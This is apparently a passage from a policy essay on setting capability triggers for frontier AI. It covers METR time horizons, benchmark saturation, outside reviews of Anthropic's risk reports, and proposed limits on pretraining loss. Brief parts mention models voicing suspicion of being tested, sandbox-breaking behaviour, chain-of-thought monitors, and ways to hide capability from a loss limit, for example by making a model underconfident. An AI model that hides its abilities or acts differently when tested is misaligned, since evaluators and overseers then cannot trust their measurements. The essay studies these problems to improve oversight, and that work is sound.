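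Opus 4.6 seems closer to the second situation. It passed most of its research tests, though it didn't ace the compiler or hard forecasting tests. It also failed tasks that a junior colleague would have found straightforward, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. The objection is more convincing as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic chose the tests and the pass marks, and it had described the six machine-learning tasks as "load-bearing" for its assessment, so it is reasonable to ask it for better evidence before it dismisses the results.

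The main reply is that a strict presumption makes bad tests decisive. On the research projects, Opus 4.5 scored 0.004 above the mark, which could easily come from how staff graded partial successes. A company that had to halt development over such a result would be acting on noise. Rule-out tests are particularly prone to this problem because many harmless models pass them.

A strict presumption could also encourage worse testing. A company that knows a high score will cost it money has an incentive to choose tests that models fail for irrelevant reasons, or to put less effort into elicitation. The resulting low score would then appear to rule out the capability. Supporters can answer that the same incentive exists whenever a high score leads to costly safeguards, and that a presumption at least rewards a company for building a harder test. That answer works only if someone outside the company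 checks the new test.

Staff surveys have a conflict of interest too. A "yes" could oblige a respondent's employer to add costly safeguards or delay a product, and by November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Still, the people who work with a model every day are in the best position to judge it, and a company can reduce their incentive to understate the model's abilities. Anthropic partly did this by committing to the misalignment report for models more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever the survey showed. Anonymous answers would also help, although the company could not then have asked the five respondents what they meant.

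Judgement can draw on evidence that no test provides, such as months of ordinary use. This will matter more if models get better at recognising tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions of Anthropic's November model (Mythos 5.2 and the more restricted Fable 5.2) voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

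However, it is hard to hold a company to a judgement that nobody could have predicted. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about biology, where he agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the next threshold but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an earlier review of Opus 4.6, noted a lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could do. Anthropic could list such tasks before testing a model and commit to treating success on a certain number of them as a sign that the model has crossed the threshold. This would still draw on its staff's expertise but prevent them from changing the standard after seeing the results.

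### Outside reviewers with inside access

At Anthropic, employees who evaluate a model write a report, and a separate internal team criticises it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decide which safeguards the model needs. Everyone involved in the decision works for Anthropic, although the company consults outside experts on the results.

METR's reviews show that an outsider can find flaws in a company's evidence. For the Risk Report, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up, and some results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR needed this access to discover the missing answer and the loaded wording. But Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. If a company can veto publication, readers can't tell whether it has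 published every review it received or only the favourable ones.

The review also came too late to affect the release. METR began in March, a month after Anthropic had published the system card, and finished at the end of April. METR was confident partly because the model had been in public use for months without incident, which no reviewer could have observed before release. For Mythos 5.2, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but was not certain.

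For its report on acceleration, METR had broader access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company was unwilling to publish exactly what was speeding up its research, partly for commercial reasons and partly because others could use the information to speed up their own.

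Anthropic has separately committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. They could see surveys before staff answered them and follow the evidence as it came in, which would address the delay in METR's review. Their independence would depend on who chose and paid them, and on whether they could publish their disagreements.

A company can also let a body other than its management decide whether to seek a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

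## The case for extending the scale with harder and open-ended tests

Supporters of harder tests would rather replace a test that no longer works than rely on a presumption or a staff survey. Japan's tsunami forecasters likewise installed new seismometers that could measure a huge earthquake without going off the scale. Supporters also want to link each new test to the old one, so that a developer doesn't have to guess where last year's trigger belongs on this year's scale.

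### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 60% on one benchmark is not directly comparable to 60% on another. METR addresses this by measuring task difficulty in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using two collections of longer tasks and 66 new shorter ones. It estimated the time horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

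METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks.
2. It runs the model six times on each task, and software scores the results.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
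4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so each doubling counts as an equal step. The formula is the item response model with human time in place of difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours, which is halfway between one and 16 hours on the logarithmic scale.

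A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, not the model's chance on each one. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the scale ran out

METR can locate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, only if the test collection includes tasks that the model usually fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the longest tasks in the collection at about 30 human hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for that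 estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

Such a wide interval makes a trigger hard to apply. If a developer had set the trigger at 40 hours, a working week, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 would be far below it, but the top of the interval would be well above it. The trigger would not fire, but the developer could not rule out that the model had passed it.

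An invented example shows why a few long tasks matter so much. Suppose a model completes 95% of one-hour tasks and seven out of ten 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 49 hours. If the model completes eight of the ten long tasks instead, the curve crosses 50% at about 190 hours. Both estimates are beyond the longest task, where METR would be extrapolating without data.

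METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could shift the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 8 or 20 hours. Cotra, who also works at METR, points out that there are few long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guesses. Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. METR (2026) found that a March correction to its statistical model cut their horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

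*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview then reached the upper edge of the range, at roughly 16 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The result is therefore best treated as right-censored, meaning "at least 16 hours".

METR published a longer version of the test on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take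 a person about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that METR restored some of the lost range within about half a year of its notice.

### Linking new tests to old ones

A longer test preserves an old trigger only if its results match the old ones where the two tests overlap. When METR released an earlier expansion of its task collection in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). It left out the others because companies had withdrawn them, they needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, or they had never been near the frontier. A developer that wants to link its own tests should therefore keep working copies of its old models.

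The research group Epoch AI links many benchmarks at once in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a version of the item response model in which whole benchmarks replace questions. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, each model has an ability, and Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, but enough models must have scores on both an older benchmark and a newer one.

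For example, if a model scores 73% on an old test and 27% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1, the new test is two units harder. A later model may score 98% on the old test and 88% on the new one. Both scores place the later model's ability about four units above the old test's difficulty, but the new test measures that ability more precisely.

Linking the old test's scale to the harder test's scale depends on models that score in the middle of both tests. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for a model's position on the scale is about 0.9 units wide at a score of 73%, but about 2.5 units wide at 98%, which is too imprecise for converting an old trigger to the new scale.

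Adding saturated benchmarks to an index doesn't raise its ceiling much, because the few unsaturated ones still provide most of the information about the strongest models. If those few test mathematics, the top of the index largely measures mathematics, and a trigger for cyberattack capability based on it could be met too early or too late.

Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR relied partly on this index to estimate the acceleration at Anthropic. An error at the top of the index could therefore make progress look faster or slower than it is.

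### Comparing transcripts from a saturated test

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether reading transcripts can show that one AI model is better than another when both get full marks on a test. A transcript is the full record of how a model solved a task, including its reasoning and tool use.

The researchers simulated saturation with older models so that they could check predictions against a known answer. They divided releases into six-month periods and took the three strongest models from each. Questions that all three answered correctly formed the "saturated" set for the next period's models. The researchers used the remaining questions to calculate each new model's true ability with an item response model, and withheld those questions from the prediction methods. Each method received up to 100 saturated questions with only the new model's correct answers,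 so it could not infer ability from the score.

The main experiment covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers compared four methods with a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the previous period's models.

| Method | How it predicts ability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Assumes the previous period's average | 1.37 |
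| Transcript features | Uses simple properties such as length and style | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | Converts the text of a transcript into a list of numbers | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge grades one transcript at a time | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge decides which of two transcripts came from the more capable model | 0.26 |

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two correct solutions to the same task and sees each pair in both orders. Comparisons between older models show how the judge's preferences relate to known differences in ability, and comparisons with a new model then place it on the same scale. Pairwise judging was the only method significantly better than the baseline across all four subjects combined, and its improvement was clearest in coding and cybersecurity.

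It reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3, but the typical error fell by a factor of only 2.3, from about 1.17 units to 0.51. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it assumed that new models were no better than the average old one. A fairer comparison would include a forecast based on the recent trend.

The remaining error is large for a trigger. In cybersecurity, the top score in the experiment rose by about 0.8 units between late 2025 and early 2026. At that rate, a typical error of 0.5 units equals nearly four months of progress, and a 95% interval would cover about 15 months. That is about as wide as METR's interval for Opus 4.6, although pairwise judging requires no new tasks.

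Developers can use the method more easily than outsiders can, because companies often hide their models' reasoning from the public. When the researchers removed this reasoning from the transcripts, the error rose by a factor of three to four in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even without the reasoning, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tested on coding. Its error also did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the older ones.

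The method did worst on the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In mathematics, it placed five of them 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three conventional models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text only about halved the error, so the longer transcripts were not the only cause.

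The underestimates were larger than the strongest model's gain in mathematics over that half-year, about 1.5 units. A trigger based on pairwise judging could therefore have missed one of the largest jumps in the data. The method is a reasonable stopgap for models of a familiar kind while a developer builds a harder test, but the developer should not use it to rule out a capability after a major change in how models work.

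### Unsolved problems

A question that nobody has answered has no answer key that could be wrong and no solution that could have leaked. Mathematicians have started to use such questions as tests. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, has a set of open problems, and a project called First Proof has posed research questions to AI systems.

Success on a famous problem is strong evidence of ability. Zvi, in *AI #196*, credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He reports that the proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that Anthropic has used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If the proof is correct, a trigger for mathematical research ability would have little left to measure. But because the credit is shared, the result doesn't by itself show what Claude could do alone.

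A model's failure on an open problem is weak evidence of low capability, because every human expert has failed too. Nobody knows beforehand how hard the problem is, so a developer can't place it on a scale or calculate a safety margin from it. Each problem can also be used only once, since later models may have read the solution. Developers can partly avoid this by giving several models the same batch of new problems at the same time.

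Open problems are better for showing that a model has a capability than for showing that it lacks one. They also work better for testing mathematical ability than for testing weapons capabilities, because a computer can check a proof, but a developer could confirm a new method of making a pathogen only by doing dangerous work.

### The expenditure horizon

Test designers can also remove the ceiling by setting tasks where the goal is the best possible result. METR (2026) proposed such a measure for optimisation problems, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets the agent achieves more for the same money, and at larger budgets the human does.

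METR's first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI judge to estimate the work behind each record. METR concluded that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

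METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including computing costs, to improve a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the largest real gain, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest, so METR judged the models' contribution modest.

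The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two leading models' ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some rejected ideas exploited the exact finishing line and would not have helped elsewhere. A reviewer who knew the problem found weaknesses that the score did not reflect.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
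|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If a 1% improvement costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by 96% and the two models swap ranks. METR considers the ranking roughly stable, but a developer could not safely set a trigger at a level such as $5,000 without a much better estimate of human costs. The percentage improvement at a fixed budget would be a steadier basis for a trigger because it doesn't depend on human wages.

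The measure also has an upper limit. It assumes that an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's, so that the person gives better value once the budget is large enough. An agent that gives better value at every budget has no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across AI research, the research would be automated under many definitions. Losing the measurement would then be a trigger in itself, although a very late one.

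METR's trial covered only agents working alone, and models have since improved. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the trial did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger study by an AI company, with 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the speedrun. In their best runs, reported in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap that the company measured and Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%. Fable 5's run took 8.7 days. Even so, the results show that an open-ended test can separate recent models by a wide margin.

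### Tasks that need judgement

Much research lacks the clear score of an optimisation contest. METR's November update therefore included tasks in which models had to exercise judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change but said researchers needed to do much more of this work.

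The evaluation-design task has plenty of headroom, but a test that every model fails is also of little use for comparing them. A developer could use the first useful design as a trigger, much like the first complete attack in the TLO cyber test. To see whether models were getting close, it would need reviewers to award partial marks consistently.

Harder, open-ended tasks partly answer critics who think METR has been extending the wrong scale. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks were unrealistic and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledged that the tasks involved no interaction with other agents and rarely punished mistakes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do in real research.

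OpenAI's internal data give the objection some support. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. On real work, then, the task length at which agents succeeded half the time was at most a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's new tasks.

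Some of that difference comes from how each organisation measures human time. METR's professionals begin with little knowledge of a task's background, so they probably take longer than staff who know the project. A 40-hour trigger on METR's scale should therefore not be read as 40 hours of a researcher's normal work. OpenAI's own tasks have more headroom, and a company could track them alongside a benchmark, as long as it kept the mix of tasks steady.

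### The cost and speed of building tests

Human baselines are expensive for long tasks. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, even if every attempt succeeded. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, thinks hiring specialists could easily raise the cost above $1 million.

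The time required also grows as models improve. If horizons double every four months, a developer will need tasks eight times as long after a year to keep the same ratio of task length to horizon. Fifty tasks of 256 hours, with two attempts each, would take 25,600 hours.

Large developers can afford this. At $50 an hour, those 25,600 hours cost about $1.3 million. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Independent groups such as METR have less money, so developers could pay for the baselines while the independent groups keep control of the tasks.

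The time these tests take is harder to reduce by spending more. A hundred people can do a hundred tasks at once, but a 256-hour task still takes one person more than six working weeks. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months from 32 hours, then after about a year and a half one human attempt at a task of that length will take four months of full-time work, and the length will have doubled again by the time the attempt ends.

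New models also arrive while a test is under construction. Since GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024, the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index has typically stayed there for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. METR needs one to two weeks just to run its existing tasks on a new model.

Test builders therefore have to guess how capable models will be when the test is ready, and their guesses have been too low. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that prediction was much too conservative. *Think Fast*, a project that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, predicted horizons of about 30 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. Astra had nearly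 saturated the project's tasks, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

The METR researcher who estimated the baseline costs predicted that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. This is plausible for time horizons. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the best models to about 250 hours by mid-2027. The forecast is less certain for judgement tasks, where models have only begun to make progress.

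Supporters of harder tests reasonably reply that a rough estimate of how long a task takes humans is often enough for a baseline. If experts misjudge a task's length by a factor of two, the error amounts to one doubling, or about four months of progress. That is much smaller than the uncertainty METR faced when it had too few long tasks for Opus 4.6. Estimates could also come from work people have already done, such as the NanoGPT records, although METR's trial shows how uncertain those estimates can be.

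A developer also doesn't have to keep extending a test. If a capability threshold corresponds to 40-hour tasks, the test needs tasks somewhat longer than that to measure models on both sides of the threshold. Once a model has clearly crossed it, the developer must apply the safeguards whether the model's time horizon is 60 hours or 600. The developer needs longer tasks only for the next threshold, and can start building them as soon as it sets that threshold, while its models are still well below it.

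## The case for limits on pretraining loss

Harder tests take months to build and eventually have to be replaced too. Measuring pretraining loss requires no tasks, graders or human baselines, and AI companies already do it to guide their research. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to help set shared limits on development.

### How loss works

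In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text and code. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, turns the resulting base model into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems.

To measure loss, developers run the base model on text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

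loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a short line of code has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 80%, 10% and 25%. Their losses are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 1.39, which average 1.15. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here about 3.2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives the third token 20% instead of 10% has an average loss of 0.98 and a perplexity of 2.7.

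Loss can keep falling after a benchmark score has stopped rising. A multiple-choice test gives full marks once a model picks the right answer. But if a model raises the probability of the right token from 90% to 95%, its loss on that token falls from 0.105 to 0.051, even though its best guess is the same. No model will reach a loss of zero, because that would require certainty about every token, and people don't write that predictably.

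Loss has practical advantages too. A base model predicts text without tools or elaborate prompts, so poor elicitation is much less of a problem than on a hacking test. Developers can also estimate the loss of a large training run from smaller ones, so they could often tell beforehand whether the run would cross a limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

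### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki reports the values as "log-perplexity", another name for loss, and links each one to an ability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
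| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects it to be transformative |

Pachocki thinks of a model as a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. The differences in loss look small, but if all the models used the same tokens, a file that GPT-3.5 could compress to 100 kilobytes would take up 92 kilobytes with GPT-4 and 77 with the later model.

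Pachocki thinks the abilities in the table emerged from better prediction, and that later training mostly brought them out. The mathematics results came suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks a similar jump in AI research could come as soon as 2027 and produce a rush of improvements to pretraining. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

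He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses such a model. He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. Pachocki leaves the value of the first limit open.

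Pachocki's limit is meant to cover abilities that nobody has identified yet, unlike a trigger tied to one known danger. That is its main attraction, because a company can't build a benchmark for a danger it hasn't thought of, and better monitoring should help with many dangers.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November, two weeks or less after METR analysed the figures, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Hours earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had announced that the company was postponing the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic did this without a numerical limit, so a company can stop before a large run without first setting a loss figure.

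### The acceleration in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, which cover 13 models. They estimated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit.

How much warning a limit gives depends heavily on which rate is used. A developer whose model has a loss of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's window in five or six months at the new rate, but in about three years at the old one.

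The old rate in the sevenfold comparison is also an average of one early jump and a long plateau. Over the whole period before the break, loss fell by roughly 0.08 at that rate, which is the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later.

A less alarming explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. OpenAI's account partly supports it. The company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research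 and computing power, and less to automation, but adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and the window is further away than the new rate suggests. Losses from small experimental models would help settle the question. If they fell steadily through 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's methods were improving all along and the company was late to apply them at scale. If they instead fell abruptly in 2026, research probably sped up.

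The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. Researchers who have spent years choosing between designs by their loss on the same small dataset may also have adapted their methods to its quirks. Results on a second dataset they had never used would show whether that had happened.

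Even a real sevenfold acceleration in loss would not mean that ability was growing seven times as fast. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that equal steps in Elo ratings or on the Epoch Capabilities Index need not be equal gains in ability, and the same applies to loss. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of development had roughly doubled concerns a different company and measure, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the sevenfold figure.

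### Comparing and gaming the figures

Pachocki names four weaknesses of his proposal. The first is that companies' figures are hard to compare, because the companies train and test their models on different data and use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

Suppose two models each give a 12-character line of code a total probability of one in 20. The first model's tokenizer splits the line into four tokens, and the second's splits it into three. The first model has a loss of 0.75 nats per token and the second has a loss of 1.00, although they predict the line equally well. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens removes the difference and gives both models a loss of 0.36 bits per byte.

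Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested using bits per byte when Microsoft published its own loss figure. Mowshowitz quotes that figure, which is 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and close to the loss of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test data. OpenAI's own series may be less consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. If the new tokenizer packs more code into each token, the change would hide some of the progress during the plateau.

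These problems are fairly easy to fix. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset without much difficulty (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The third party would have to keep the dataset secret, because otherwise it could end up in the next round of training.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. A limit on loss gives a company a reason to make its model look worse, and Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme way to do it. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing one, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this at once. A subtler method would be to make the model underconfident. If the model gave the right token 70% instead of 90%, its loss on that token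 would more than triple, from 0.11 to 0.36, but its best guess would stay the same.

Auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to recover abilities that the company had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or adds data that worsens its loss in a way that further training can't easily undo. A company could have good technical reasons for either. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the most blatant gaming and the standard to improve over time, which seems reasonable if auditors get access to the code, data and model. Pachocki doesn't specify who would judge compliance.

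### Progress that loss misses

OpenAI's plateau is the best evidence against relying on loss alone. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, companies taught models to reason at length before answering and trained them heavily with reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from such methods, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks models could complete would have grown around thirtyfold in that time. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss could have missed nearly all of that growth.

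Pachocki acknowledges the problem, saying that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. He thinks a complete system for pacing AI development would have to mitigate the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

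Caputo (2025) raised this objection before Pachocki's proposal, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The paper warned that laws in several countries assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason at the time of use. OpenAI's flat pretraining losses in those years fit that warning. The steep fall in 2026 suggests that pretraining later became a major source of progress again, so a rule that ignored pretraining would also have a gap.

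Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite a limit on pretraining loss. If so, developers could fully comply with the limit and still create the danger it was meant to prevent. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because an incomplete standard could later be expanded to cover other kinds of progress.

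### The unknown floor

A benchmark has an effective ceiling, and loss has a floor. Some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. A programmer may name a variable "count" or "total" for no particular reason, and if both names are equally likely, no model can average a loss below 0.69 on that choice. A model's loss is therefore the sum of two parts:

loss = floor + excess

The floor is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the data, and the excess is the part a better model could still remove. Pachocki says nobody knows where the floor is. He expects progress in perplexity to appear slower as models approach it, while smaller improvements correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

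The table shows why this matters for a limit at 0.70, assuming, for illustration, that each equal step in ability removes 10% of the remaining excess.

| Assumed floor | Excess at a loss of 0.76 | Excess at a loss of 0.70 | Steps in ability between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 8.7 |

The same 0.06 fall in loss could be a modest improvement or a huge one. If a developer set the next limit another 0.06 lower, at 0.64, and the floor were 0.66, no model could reach the limit, just as no model could reach a trigger set above a benchmark's effective ceiling.

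Measurement error also matters more near the floor. If the floor is 0.60, an error of 0.01 is 6% of the excess over the floor at a loss of 0.76, but 25% at 0.64. Benchmarks lose precision similarly near the top of their scale. Loss therefore has a limited range too, although no model has visibly reached the end of it.

The loss floor is harder to locate than a benchmark's ceiling. Auditors can find a benchmark's effective ceiling by checking the answer key and repairing broken tasks, but they have no equivalent way to measure how predictable a codebase is. Researchers can estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the losses of models of different sizes, but the estimate depends on the shape they assume for the curve beyond the largest model. Switching to new data wouldn't solve this, because every dataset has an unknown floor of its own.

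Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about the floor or the weak link between loss and practical tasks. They think both affect only when to apply a limit, and that developers should slow down now in any case. That is a fair answer if the goal is to slow progress in general, but it doesn't help a developer that wants a trigger for a particular capability, because the purpose of a trigger is to determine when to act.

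### What builds up behind a limit

A limit on loss would not stop researchers from finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", a stock of discoveries that companies have made but not used. Someone could leak or steal them. If the companies relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, progress could also catch up very quickly to where it would have been without the limit.

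If unused methods kept improving at the 2026 rate during a six-month pause, the first model afterwards could have a loss about 0.08 lower than the last one. That drop would match the whole step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a single release, and it might take the model past several capability thresholds at once. This would cause problems for every other trigger a company has, so companies would need to raise the limit in small stages and test at each stage.

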